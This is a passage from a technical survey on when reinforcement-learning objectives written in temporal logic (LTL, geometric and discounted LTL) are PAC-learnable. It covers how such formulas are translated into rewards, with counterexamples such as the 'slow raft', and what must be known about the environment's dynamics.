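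For an LTL formula, f is 1 on runs that satisfy it and 0 on the rest. Values that differ by less than 1 must then be equal, so the condition with ε = 0.5 requires the first H steps to determine whether a run satisfies the formula. The uniformly continuous LTL formulas are therefore exactly the finitary ones. F flag is not uniformly continuous because, for any H, a robot that has spent the first H steps at the dock may still reach the flag or may never reach it.

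For discounted reward, the horizon is easy to calculate. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Everything after the first n steps contributes at most

0.99ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.99ⁿ⁺² + … = 0.99ⁿ/(1 − 0.99).

This is at most 0.01 when 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.0001, which holds for n ≥ 917. The first 917 steps therefore determine the total to within 0.01, which is one ten-thousandth of its maximum possible value of 100.

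The proof of the general result cuts the objective off in the same way. Given ε, the learner takes an H for which runs with the same first H steps differ in value by at most ε/3. It then replaces f with an objective that ignores everything after step H, by giving each run the value it would have if a standard continuation, chosen in advance, followed its first H steps. Finally, it treats each history of up to H steps as a separate state, pays the whole value as a reward at step H, and applies ORLC with accuracy ε/3. The resulting policy is ε-optimal for f, since the replacement may misjudge the learned policy by ε/3 and the best policy by another ε/3, and ORLC may lose a further ε/3. (The published proof divides ε by two and omits one of these errors, which affects a constant but not the theorem.)

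Treating histories as states shows that a finite number of samples is enough, but it is impractical. With three states, two actions and a horizon of 917, the number of histories has more than 700 digits, so the 2023 paper requires only a finite sample bound, not a polynomial one. For most objectives, the learner needs to remember much less. It needs no history for a discounted sum, and for a reward machine, a finite automaton that gives rewards on its transitions, it needs only the machine's current state. Even a complicated objective adds more to the computation needed for planning than to the number of samples. The earlier argument for the generative model works for any objective with values between 0 and 1 that depends only on the first H steps, because the learner still has only |S|·|A| next-state distributions to estimate.

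Uniform continuity guarantees that a suitable H exists, but the learner also has to find it. Yang and colleagues therefore require the objective to be *computable*, meaning that some program can read a run step by step and output the objective's value to any requested precision after finitely many steps. Every computable objective is uniformly continuous because the program's output depends only on the steps it has read. To find H, the learner runs the program on every possible sequence of length 1, then of length 2, and so on, until it reaches a length at which the program finishes on every sequence without needing another step. Computable objectives are therefore PAC-learnable in computing time as well as in samples.

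Yang's 2025 thesis gives two examples showing that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The first objective gives the value 0 to the single sequence abaabaaab…, in which the blocks of a's keep growing, and 1 to every other sequence. It is not continuous, because a run can follow this sequence for any number of steps and then depart from it. But the learner needs no samples and can output any memoryless policy, because such a policy turns the environment into a finite Markov chain, which produces this exact sequence with probability 0. The second objective adds a constant that no program can compute to an ordinary computable objective. The sum is not computable, but the learner can ignore the constant because it doesn't affect which policy is best. Both examples are artificial, and Yang conjectures that the condition covers most, if not all, of the learnable objectives in the literature.

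### Operators that expire or lose weight

A designer who wants "eventually" and "always" without a fixed deadline can redefine the operators so that the distant future counts for less. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) does this with geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator expires with constant probability θ at every step. F_θ flag is true if the robot reaches the flag before the operator expires, and G_θ ¬water is true if the robot stays out of the water until the operator expires. A run's value is the probability, over the random expiry times, that the formula is true.

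The operator G_θ, which expires with probability θ at each step, was designed to have the robustness to small estimation errors that discounted reward has and plain LTL lacks. Suppose a robot leaves a good state with probability q at each step. Raising q from 0 to 0.001 lowers the value of G good, the probability that the robot stays in the good state forever, from 1 to 0. The value of G_θ good is about θ/(θ + q), the probability that the operator expires before the robot leaves, so with θ = 0.1 it falls only from 1 to about 0.99.

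Littman and colleagues compile a formula into a small MDP and combine it with the environment. The small MDP's random transitions represent the expiry of operators. In one example, the agent has to reach a red cell without touching a blue one, then reach a green cell. Combining this task with a 25-cell grid produces an MDP with 98 states, which an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm can solve. The resulting policies tend to finish tasks quickly, because an operator may expire at each extra step.

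Yang and colleagues later proved that every geometric LTL formula is computable and therefore PAC-learnable. Their proof waits for a step at which all the operators expire together, after which nothing in the run can affect the formula. If the operators have expiry probabilities θ₁, …, θₖ, this happens at each step with probability θ₁·…·θₖ, which gives the horizon

H = log ε / log(1 − θ₁·…·θₖ).

With θ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, H is 459 for one operator and about 46,000 for two. This bound is loose. For example, waiting for the outer operator to expire and then the inner one is enough to settle G_θ F_θ flag and takes about 200 steps on average, whereas waiting for both to expire simultaneously takes about 10,000.

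The operators of discounted LTL, which Shaull Almagor, Udi Boker and Orna Kupferman introduced for verification, discount by a fixed factor λ < 1 per step instead of expiring at random. F_λ flag is worth λⁿ if the robot first reaches the flag after n steps, and 0 if it never does. G_λ ¬water is worth 1 − λⁿ if the robot first enters the water after n steps, and 1 if it never does. Geometric LTL with θ = 1 − λ gives these formulas the same values, up to the convention for counting the first step.

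Discounted LTL and geometric LTL differ once a formula combines operators. Suppose λ = 0.99 and a robot reaches the flag after 50 steps but enters the water after 200. Then F_λ flag has value 0.61 and G_λ ¬water has value 0.87. Discounted LTL gives their conjunction the smaller value, 0.61. Geometric LTL multiplies the values, because the two operators expire independently, and gives 0.52. In plain LTL, this run violates F flag ∧ G ¬water.

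Alur and colleagues show that a PAC algorithm exists for discounted LTL, and that an optimal policy may need infinite memory if the operators have different discount factors. With a single discount factor, finite memory is enough, and a reward machine can express the formula exactly. For mixed factors, they list computing an optimal policy as an open problem even when the environment is known. This is consistent with the PAC result because an ε-optimal policy, unlike an exactly optimal one, can ignore the distant future.

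Discounting also gives partial credit for formulas that no run can satisfy. One of Alur and colleagues' examples is G p ∧ F ¬p, "p always holds, and at some point it does not". In plain LTL, every policy has value 0 for this formula. With λ = 0.99, a policy that keeps p true for 69 steps and then makes it false has value almost 0.5, because it gets about half the credit for "always" by keeping p true that long and about half the credit for "eventually" by then making it false. A designer who wrote this formula by mistake would get a policy that balances its two halves.

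### Slow environments no longer count

All these guarantees hold even in M₁ and M₂, because with a deadline or a discount a slow enough exit is worth almost nothing. Suppose the robot has 15 steps to reach the flag. The right action then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a learner that bases its choice on the first exit it sees, and otherwise tosses a coin, needs only 230 samples from the dock, whatever p is:

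- If p is above about 0.007, the learner has at least an 80% chance of seeing an exit, and a coin toss is right half the time otherwise. Its chance of choosing wrongly is at most 0.1.
- If p is smaller, the right action succeeds less than 10% of the time, so the wrong one is also within 0.1 of optimal.

This learner needs about H·ln(1/(2δ))/ε samples for a horizon of H steps. This number is finite for every H but grows without limit as H increases, which is consistent with the impossibility result for F flag.

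Discounting works in the same way. When the robot always takes the right action, the value of F_λ flag is the sum of λⁱ times the probability of leaving at step i:

Σ λⁱ p(1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹ = λp/(1 − λ + λp).

With λ = 0.99 and p = 0.0001, this is about 0.0098. The wrong action is worth 0, so it is still within ε = 0.01 of optimal. For G_λ ¬water, the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one about 0.9902. As Alur and colleagues note, any policy scores well on the discounted safety property when exits take long enough. A policy that always takes the wrong action can therefore meet the discounted guarantee, even though it is certain to end in the water.

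A discount factor closer to 1 gives slower exits more weight but lengthens the horizon. The table shows how much the right action is worth for F_λ flag and how many steps determine the value to within 0.01.

| Discount factor λ | Steps that matter | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 459 | 0.50 | 0.0098 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9999 | about 46,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.0099 |
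| 0.999999 | about 4.6 million | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

For every discount factor λ, there are some environments in which the learner may choose either action. At ε = 0.01, this happens when p is below roughly (1 − λ)/100. The designer can lower this threshold by raising λ, but never to zero, and has to choose λ without knowing p.

With a fixed horizon, the right action succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴴ, which is close to pH when pH is small. For p = 0.0001 and H = 100, this is just under 0.01, so a learner with ε = 0.01 may again choose either action. At H = 1,000 the probability is about 0.095, so the learner has to find the right action. The success probability reaches 0.99 only at a horizon of about 46,000 steps.

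Whether this is a real loss depends on the task. If the robot's battery lasts 1,000 steps, an exit that usually takes 10,000 hardly affects what the robot can achieve, and the bounded formula describes the task better than F flag does. If the robot is to work near water for years, a policy that is near-optimal for the first 1,000 steps may almost always stay dry for that long and fall in later.

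## Can a reward function stand in for the formula?

Most algorithms for temporal logic tasks translate the formula into rewards and give these to a standard learner such as Q-learning. The formula cannot inherit all the guarantees of discounted reward this way. If a translation kept every policy's value the same, a PAC algorithm for discounted reward would also be a PAC algorithm for F flag, and no such algorithm exists. However, a translation that changes the values could still be useful if the best policy for the rewards is also the best policy for the formula.

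Alur and colleagues studied this weaker requirement, calling a translation *optimality-preserving* if every policy that is optimal for the rewards is also optimal for the formula. The rewards may depend on the environment's states, actions and labels, but not on its transition probabilities, which the designer doesn't know. The same reward function therefore has to work for all possible transition probabilities. They proved that no optimality-preserving translation exists from reachability to discounted reward.

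### The slow raft

Their counterexample has four states, which we can picture as a dock, a flag, a patch of water and a raft. At the dock, the robot can *cross* or *board* the raft. Crossing takes it to the flag with probability c and otherwise into the water, which it can't leave. If it boards, the raft lands at the flag with probability q at each step and otherwise keeps drifting. Crossing therefore satisfies F flag (eventually reach the flag) with probability c, while boarding satisfies it with probability 1 whenever q is above zero.

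Suppose the designer pays a reward of 1 on arrival at the flag, with discount factor γ. Crossing is then worth c, and boarding is worth γq/(1 − γ + γq). With c = 0.9, q = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, crossing is worth 0.9 and boarding only 0.09, so the reward-optimal robot crosses and ends up in the water one time in ten. Raising γ to 0.9999 lifts boarding to 0.91, which is just enough. But if the raft is ten times slower, boarding is worth 0.50 and the robot crosses again. Boarding wins only if

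(1 − γ)/γ < q(1 − c)/c,

and the right-hand side consists entirely of probabilities that the designer doesn't know.

A different reward function, such as one with a bonus for boarding, would not help. Suppose that some choice of rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor below 1 preserves optimality for all values of c and q.

1. Set c = 1 and q = 0. Crossing always succeeds and the raft never lands, so the run that crosses must earn more than the run that drifts forever. Call the difference g.
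2. Choose a step t late enough that all rewards after it add up to at most g/2.
3. Make q positive, but so small that the raft is almost certainly still drifting at step t. Boarding can gain little more than g/2 from this, so crossing still earns more.
4. Lower c very slightly below 1. Crossing loses almost nothing, so it still earns more than boarding.

The rewards now favour crossing, which fails with probability 1 − c, over boarding, which never fails. This contradicts the assumption. The argument lets the rewards depend on history in any way, so it rules out every discounted reward machine and even reward functions with unlimited memory. Alur and colleagues note that a small modification gives the same result for safety.

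### Changing the environment along with the objective

Many practical schemes also change the environment, for example by adding an automaton or an extra state. Alur and colleagues define a *sampling-based reduction* to cover these. It builds a new environment that the learner can simulate using only its simulator for the old one. Each new state x contains an old state s(x), possibly with some extra memory. A new step either moves without touching the old environment, or samples one old transition and then updates the memory. The new transition probabilities therefore have the form

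P′(x, b, y) = u(x, b, y) + Σₐ v(x, b, a, y) · P(s(x), a, s(y)),

where P is the unknown transition function and the designer chooses u and v. The reduction also includes a rule that turns each policy for the new environment into one for the old. The product MDP is the simplest example: u is zero, and v just keeps track of the automaton.

A learner rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, so Alur and colleagues also ask whether a reduction is *robust*. A reduction is robust if, for every ε, there is some ε′ such that any ε′-optimal policy in the new environment gives an ε-optimal policy in the old one. Every robust reduction is optimality-preserving, but an optimality-preserving reduction may not be robust.

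The raft example shows why no robust reduction leads from safety or reachability to discounted reward. Let environment A have c = 1 and q = 0, and let environment A_δ have c = 1 − δ and q = δ. By the formula for P′, the two new environments differ by at most δ in each probability. Discounted reward tolerates small errors, so when δ is small, an optimal policy for the new A_δ is near-optimal for the new A. A robust reduction would turn this policy into a near-optimal policy for A. But the same reduction must also turn it into an optimal policy for A_δ, and the only one is to board, which is worth 0 in A and so is not near-optimal there.

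This result does not follow from the impossibility of a PAC guarantee, because ε′ can depend on the unknown probabilities and a PAC sample bound cannot.

Alur and colleagues left open whether a reduction could preserve optimality without being robust. The raft example also rules this out for discounted reward when the new environment is finite. Such an environment has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, and for each δ at least one of them is optimal. Some policy must therefore be optimal for infinitely many values of δ as δ shrinks to zero. Discounted value changes continuously with the probabilities, so this policy is also optimal at δ = 0. The reduction would have to turn it into a policy that is optimal for F flag both in A and in some A_δ, but no such policy exists.

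### Rewards from a Rabin automaton

Several reward schemes were already in use before these results. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) start from a deterministic Rabin automaton. In the product MDP, they assign a positive reward to the good states of one Rabin pair (those a run must visit infinitely often), a negative reward to its bad states (those it may visit only finitely often), and zero to all other states. They train a separate policy for each pair.

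They also stated a theorem that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair, the learner will find such a policy when the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) refuted the theorem with two counterexamples in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

The first is a grid of two rows and two columns. The agent must eventually stay forever in one of two cells, labelled g₀ and g₁, and must never enter a third, labelled b. The formula is (F G g₀ ∨ F G g₁) ∧ G ¬b. The agent can *rest* where it is or *go*, which moves it along its row or its column at random. From the starting cell, *go* always leads to g₀ or g₁, so an agent that goes once and then rests forever satisfies the formula with probability 1.

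However, each Rabin pair rewards settling in only one of the good cells. If the reward is for g₀ and the agent lands on g₁, the policy that maximizes reward moves on. When both directions are equally likely, moving on leads to the forbidden cell half the time and back to the start otherwise. The agent's chance x of reaching g₀ satisfies x = 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 · x, so x = 2/3. An agent trained for g₁ has the same chance of reaching g₁. Both policies therefore fail a third of the time, whatever the discount factor or penalty, even though a perfect policy exists.

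The second counterexample has a single pair with no bad states, and it relies on rewards adding up. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 50% chance of making an accepting transition at every step and a 50% chance of never making one. The first policy is more likely to satisfy the formula. But a reward of 1 for each accepting transition gives the first an average of 0.1 per step and the second an average of 0.5. The second also scores higher with discounting. With γ = 0.9, its expected total is 5, while the first policy's is at most about 1.5.

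### Büchi automata and a random exit

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton avoids the problem with choosing a pair in advance by letting the agent choose during the run. The automaton has an initial part and a deterministic part that contains all the accepting states, and it moves from the first to the second by a guess. Each possible guess is an extra action in the product MDP. In the grid example, the agent can see which good cell it has reached before committing to stay there.

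How often the agent reaches acceptance remains a problem. *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses this kind of automaton and gives a fixed reward each time the agent visits an accepting set it has not yet visited in the current round. A new round begins once the agent has visited them all. The paper presents a theorem that a policy maximizing this reward also maximizes the satisfaction probability. According to Alur and colleagues, however, fixed-reward schemes do not always preserve optimality when the discount factor is below 1, and the 2018 paper's grid experiments used 0.9.

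Hahn and colleagues avoid this by paying at most once. They choose a number ζ between 0 and 1 and add a sink state to the product. At each accepting transition, the run goes to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as before. The agent maximizes its probability of reaching the sink. For a memoryless policy on the product, let a be the true satisfaction probability and r the probability of reaching the sink. The proof that r can stand in for a has four steps:

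1. A run that satisfies the formula makes infinitely many accepting transitions, so it is certain to reach the sink. Hence r ≥ a.
2. A run that would violate the formula can also reach the sink, but only through accepting transitions that it makes before settling into its final end component. Each of these adds at most 1 − ζ, so r ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of such transitions.
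3. There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. Let f_max be the largest f among them, and let d be the difference between the best value of a and the next best.
4. If (1 − ζ)f_max < d, a policy that is suboptimal for the formula has r < a + d. This is at most the best satisfaction probability, which in turn is at most the r of an optimal policy. The suboptimal policy therefore can't maximize r.

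The policy that maximizes the reward is therefore also optimal for the formula whenever ζ is above 1 − d/f_max. This doesn't contradict the results on reductions, because each ζ gives a different reduction and the threshold depends on the environment.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

The threshold depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose the objective is G F flag and the robot has two options. It can keep crossing between its dock and a nearby flag, slipping into the water with probability s on each crossing towards the flag. Or it can make a single jump, which has a 0.5 chance of landing it in the water and a 0.5 chance of landing it on a far bank, where it can keep visiting another flag forever without risk. The first option has satisfaction probability 0, because the robot eventually slips, and the second has 0.5.

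The jump reaches the sink with probability 0.5 for every ζ. The repeated crossings reach it with probability (1 − s)(1 − ζ)/(1 − ζ + ζs):

| Slip probability s | ζ = 0.99 | ζ = 0.9999 | ζ = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.0009 | 0.000009 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Wherever the entry is above 0.5, the learner picks the policy that is certain to fail. At s = 0.001, it picks the jump only if ζ is above about 0.999. The proof's condition is somewhat stricter than necessary, since with f_max = 999 and d = 0.5 it requires ζ above about 0.9995. In either case, 1 − ζ has to be smaller than a multiple of s, so no ζ below 1 works for every s.

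If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ works, because a policy that is certain to reach the sink has no chance of getting stuck in a rejecting end component. But this applies only to exactly optimal policies. Hahn and colleagues tested a 41-state model with two routes. The first makes accepting transitions but ends in a rejecting component, and the second makes none until it reaches an accepting component. After 20,000 episodes, Q-learning with a low ζ assigned both routes the same value, and the resulting mixture satisfied the objective half the time. The learned policy took the second route only when ζ was close to 1.

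A high ζ also slows learning. With ζ = 0.9999, a successful run makes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it reaches the sink. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) points out that such late rewards require long episodes. Its remedy amounts to discounting only at accepting transitions. If the agent earns 1 − ζ at each of these and discounts everything after it by ζ, its expected total reward is exactly the probability of reaching the sink, but the agent no longer has to wait for a rare event.

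Without any discount between accepting transitions, Q-learning can get stuck. Suppose its estimate for waiting at the dock starts at 1. Each update compares this estimate with the best estimate for the next state, which is again the dock, so the estimate never falls. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues therefore use two discount factors in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019). At accepting states, the agent earns 1 − γ_B and discounts by γ_B. Elsewhere it earns nothing and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1. They prove that each policy's value tends to its satisfaction probability as both factors approach 1, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to zero. So when γ is above some threshold, the policies that maximize the discounted reward also maximize the probability of satisfying the formula.

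The experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. With these settings, a policy that is certain to keep visiting an accepting state forever, but takes 1,000 other steps between visits, has value 0.50 instead of 1. A policy that fails from the start 40% of the time, and otherwise accepts at every step, has value 0.6, so it would rank higher. The settings were adequate for the grids in the study. In one grid, the robot learned to take a longer route that almost surely succeeds instead of a short one with a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. Whether the same settings suit another environment depends on how long its runs take to reach and revisit accepting states.

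In *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023) criticize earlier work for proving only that suitable parameters exist, or for giving bounds that are stricter than necessary. They extend the product with a counter of accepting visits and derive better bounds, but a designer still needs information about the environment to use them. In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) make the same objection to translations whose threshold depends on the transition probabilities. They use undiscounted Q-learning and avoid the stuck estimate by excluding environments in which the agent can postpone the end of a run forever. Their algorithm needs no such parameter, but it is guaranteed to converge only in the limit.

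Yang and colleagues used uniform continuity to show that the objective of Bozkurt and colleagues has a PAC guarantee when the discount factors are fixed. But the guarantee is for the discounted objective, and the designer doesn't know whether the discount factors are above the threshold. Even if they are, a policy that is near-optimal for the rewards may be further from optimal for the formula. In the raft example with γ = 0.9999 and q = 0.001, crossing earns only 0.009 less than boarding, so a learner with ε = 0.05 may choose crossing and lose 0.1 in satisfaction probability. Discount factors closer to 1 reduce the mismatch, but the guarantee then requires more samples.

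### Is the logic to blame, or the infinite horizon?

Long-run average reward doesn't discount the future, and it can express reachability exactly. Alur and colleagues use a two-state reward machine that gives a reward of 0 per step until the robot first visits the flag and 1 per step from then on. The long-run average is 1 if the robot ever reaches the flag and 0 if it never does, so every policy's expected average equals its probability of satisfying F flag. Swapping the two rewards gives the corresponding machine for safety.

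No reward machine that reads only the labels preserves optimality for G F flag in every environment, because a run can visit the flag infinitely often but so rarely that the visits hardly affect the average reward. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates every omega-regular objective to average reward, using reward machines that also depend on the environment's states and actions.

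Such exact translations are possible because average reward is as sensitive to small probabilities as the formulas are. Suppose a robot on a dry tile earns 1 for each step it stays dry, but at each step it slips with probability q onto a wet tile, where it stays forever and earns nothing. Its long-run average reward is 1 if q = 0, but 0 if q is positive, however small, because it eventually slips. The probability of satisfying G dry jumps from 1 to 0 in the same way.

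Suppose the robot also has a perfectly safe action on the dry tile, and can't tell it from the slippery one until its first slip. Always choosing the safe action gives an average of 1, and always choosing the slippery one gives 0. The argument against a PAC guarantee for F flag therefore also applies to this objective, even though no formula or automaton is involved.

The common cause is that the distant future keeps its full weight. However large H is, the first H steps of a run have no effect on its long-run average, so average reward is not uniformly continuous. Finitary formulas are written in the same logic as F flag and do have a PAC guarantee, so the logic contributes to the difficulty only by making objectives without a time limit very easy to write.

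For average reward, researchers have long dealt with this by making assumptions about the environment. Yang and colleagues cite 2002 work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, whose guarantee depends on a mixing time T, the number of steps after which a policy's expected average so far stays within ε of its long-run value. The guarantee compares their learner only with policies that mix within T steps, and the learner needs a number of steps polynomial in T. In the two-tile example, the slippery action takes about 1/(εq) steps to mix, or 10,000 for ε = 0.1 and q = 0.001, because its average stays high until well after a typical slip. With a much smaller T, the guarantee still holds, but it covers only the average the learner earns over its finite run. If q is small enough, a robot that uses the slippery action throughout will probably still be dry at the end of that run.

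## How much must be known about the environment's dynamics?

Guarantees for temporal logic objectives also need assumptions about the environment. A learner may know every transition probability, only which transitions are possible, or only a lower bound on the smallest nonzero transition probability. The less it knows, the more it has to sample, and some kinds of partial knowledge are not enough for any guarantee.

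### The full model

A designer who knows every transition probability needs no samples, because graph search and linear programming give an optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the product MDP.

Linear programming becomes slow beyond a few thousand states, so verification tools mostly use value iteration. This method gives target states the value 1 and all others 0. It then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the highest expected value of the next state under any action. The values rise towards the true probabilities. But Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that until about a decade ago, popular tools had no sound rule for when to stop.

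Suppose the robot has a single action at its dock, which takes it to the flag with probability 0.9p, takes it into the water with probability 0.1p, and otherwise keeps it at the dock. The robot eventually leaves and reaches the flag nine times in ten, so F flag has value 0.9. If p is 10⁻⁷, the first round of value iteration raises the dock's value from 0 to 0.00000009. A tool that stops when no value changes by more than 0.000001 would then report a probability of almost zero.

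Bounded value iteration avoids this error by computing a second set of values that starts at 1 and falls. The true value always lies between the two, so the tool can stop when they are within ε of each other at the initial state. However, end components can keep the upper values from falling. If the robot can also *wait* at the dock, the dock's upper value stays at 1, as the estimate in undiscounted Q-learning can. Merging each end component into a single state and keeping only the actions that can leave it solves this problem. Merging preserves the values because an agent inside an end component can reach any of its exits with probability 1. An end component with no exit and no target state gets the value 0.

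Two groups found this stopping rule independently. One of them, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, also used the two bounds to decide which states to examine (*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, 2014). On a wireless network model with five million states, their algorithm took 0.43 seconds, while the standard tool PRISM took 83 seconds. Across their benchmarks, it visited about a thousandth of the states on average.

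### Deterministic environments

If the learner knows that the environment is deterministic, one visit to each state–action pair gives it the full model, from which it can compute an exactly optimal policy, with no ε or δ. With a generative model, this takes |S|·|A| samples. With runs and resets, it takes at most |S|²·|A| steps, because the learner can reach each new pair through at most |S| − 1 transitions it has already seen. For three states and two actions, that is 6 samples or at most 18 steps.

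Data alone cannot establish that an environment is deterministic, because some transitions may be too rare to have occurred yet.

### The graph without the probabilities

As in M₁ and M₂, a learner that knows only the graph needs no samples for an objective that some policy satisfies with probability 1, because graph search finds a policy that works for every choice of probabilities on that graph.

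The graph is not enough when the best satisfaction probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose *left* and *right* each leave the dock with total probability p, sometimes for the flag and sometimes for the water. In one environment, 90% of the exits under *left* and 10% of those under *right* lead to the flag. In the other, these percentages are swapped. Both environments have the same graph and the same best value for F flag, 0.9.

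As before, let cᵢ be the probability that a policy chooses *left* at step i if the robot is still at the dock, and let C be the sum of p(1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹cᵢ over all i. The policy's value is 0.1 + 0.8C in one environment and 0.9 − 0.8C in the other. These values add up to 1, so no policy is ε-optimal in both environments if ε is below 0.4. Samples without an exit are equally likely in both environments, so the learner again needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. A single exit is no longer conclusive, because it indicates the wrong action 10% of the time. For δ = 0.01, the learner can choose the action indicated by the majority of five exits, which take 5/p samples on average to observe.

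The best value can be just as uncertain. If the share of exits that lead to the flag can be any number strictly between 0 and 1, so can the best value, and neither the graph nor samples without an exit narrow that range.

*Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) nevertheless gives a polynomial bound for LTL with knowledge of the graph. Its algorithm does not take the graph as an input, but its proof requires the learned model to have the same graph as the true one, and both Perez and colleagues and Alur and colleagues list this as an assumption. The bound also depends on a time horizon T, which must be long enough for the optimal policy's probability of having reached an accepting end component to come within ε of its eventual value. T therefore provides the information about p that the graph lacks. In the example with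 two kinds of exit, T is 2,197 steps for p = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, and about ten times as many for p = 0.0001.

The algorithm counts a state as known once it has observed every action there enough times. It then follows the policy most likely to reach either an accepting end component or an unknown state within T steps. If this policy is not already near-optimal, it has a substantial chance of reaching an unknown state. When all states are known, every estimated transition probability should be within ε/(|S|·T) of its true value. The final policy then loses at most 3ε, of which ε comes from stopping the calculation at step T and 2ε from estimation errors. The number of samples does not depend directly on the size of the automaton, although a more complicated formula may need a larger T.

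On an eight-state example with T = 15 and δ = 0.05, learning took 55,321 steps for a total tolerance of 0.05 and 274,968 steps for 0.01. These counts are roughly proportional to one over the tolerance, but the number of samples needed to estimate a probability is normally proportional to one over the square of the permitted error. The counts grow more slowly because Fu and Topcu's test for known transitions limits the variance of an estimate instead of its standard deviation. For a tolerance of 0.01, a transition with probability 1/2 passes the test after about 18,000 visits, while a 95% confidence interval as narrow as the proof requires would take over a billion visits. The learned policies were still good, with a loss of at most 0.0045, but the step counts do not measure how many steps the guarantee requires.

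Recent work on games makes similar assumptions. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, study games in which two players choose their actions simultaneously. A central learner that knows the graph controls both players during training and looks for strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. If such a game lasts H steps and pays rewards of at most R_max, the number of runs is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

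R_max²·H⁴·|S|²·|A|/(p_reach·ε²).

Here p_reach is the chance of reaching the least accessible state–action pair when the players do their best to reach it and the probabilities are the least favourable the graph allows. He and Parker compute p_reach from the graph and assume it is positive. The dock with two kinds of exit violates this assumption because its graph allows the chance of reaching the water before the flag to be arbitrarily small.

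If the objective has no deadline, He and Parker also assume that the players can reach the target with probability 1 from every state. They replace H with an effective horizon of up to |S|/p_T, where p_T is the worst-case probability of reaching the target within |S| steps. For a robot that can only wait at its dock for an exit to the flag, p_T is at most about 2p, so this horizon is at least about 1/p. Even with a fixed horizon of three steps, the learner needed 5.9 million runs at ε = 0.2 for a game with four states and four joint actions.

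### A lower bound on the transition probabilities

Suppose the learner does not know the graph, but knows a number p_min such that every possible transition has at least this probability. If it samples a state–action pair n times, it misses any particular transition with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. There are at most |S|²·|A| transitions, so the learner has seen all of them with probability at least 1 − δ once

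|S|²·|A|·(1 − p_min)ⁿ ≤ δ.

With three states, two actions, p_min = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, this takes 5,191 samples of each state-action pair, or about 31,000 in total. The learner can then find the end components by graph search.

It also needs to estimate the probabilities, and p_min limits how many samples this takes. In the example with two kinds of exit, each action's value is the probability of an exit to the flag divided by the probability of any exit. An error of 1% in each of these probabilities changes the value by at most about 2%, however small p is. More generally, a memoryless policy's probability of reaching a target is a ratio of two sums of products, in which each product contains at most one transition probability per state. If every estimate is within a small fraction η of the true probability, the value is within a fraction of about 2|S|η. Estimating a probability of at least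 p_min this accurately takes on the order of 1/(p_min·η²) samples. With a generative model, the total is therefore on the order of

|S|³·|A|/(p_min·ε²),

up to logarithmic factors.

In *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022) assume both a generative model and a lower bound on the transition probabilities, and they guarantee satisfaction of the task at near-minimal cost. Perez and colleagues mention only the generative model when they summarise this result, but M₁ and M₂ show that a generative model alone cannot be enough.

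Without a generative model, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of states. Suppose the robot has to climb ten stairs to reach the dock. Each step up succeeds with probability 0.1, and each failure sends the robot back to the bottom. The robot eventually reaches the top with probability 1, so the value of F flag depends entirely on what happens at the dock. But a learner that has to follow runs needs about ten billion attempts to get its first sample there. A lower bound p_min still makes the required number of samples finite, but that number may grow like (1/p_min)^|S|. The bound that p_min gives on the recurrence time, the number of steps a run needs to show its long-run behaviour, contains the same exponential.

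### Learning both bounds from runs

In 2014, Brázdil and colleagues gave the first PAC algorithm for reachability without a deadline in an unknown MDP. The learner follows runs from the initial state and knows p_min, an upper limit on the number of states and an upper limit on the number of actions per state. For each state–action pair it stores an upper and a lower bound on the value, and it always picks an action with the highest upper bound. After m visits to a pair, it averages the upper bounds of the m successors it has seen. If this average is more than 2ε̄ below the pair's current upper bound, the average plus ε̄ becomes the new upper bound. The lower bound rises in the mirror-image way. The number of visits is

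m = ln(6|S||A|(1 + |S||A|/ε̄)/δ)/(2ε̄²),

which is about 61,000 for six pairs with ε̄ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1.

Finding end components takes the most simulation steps. The learner simulates 3i³ steps and treats the state-action pairs that occur more than i times as an end component. The proof gives a value of i that makes the probability of error sufficiently small. With three states, two actions per state, p_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the first such simulation takes about 3 × 10³⁶ steps. For an LTL formula in Rabin form, the learner also checks whether the end component contains an accepting one, and if so treats it as a target.

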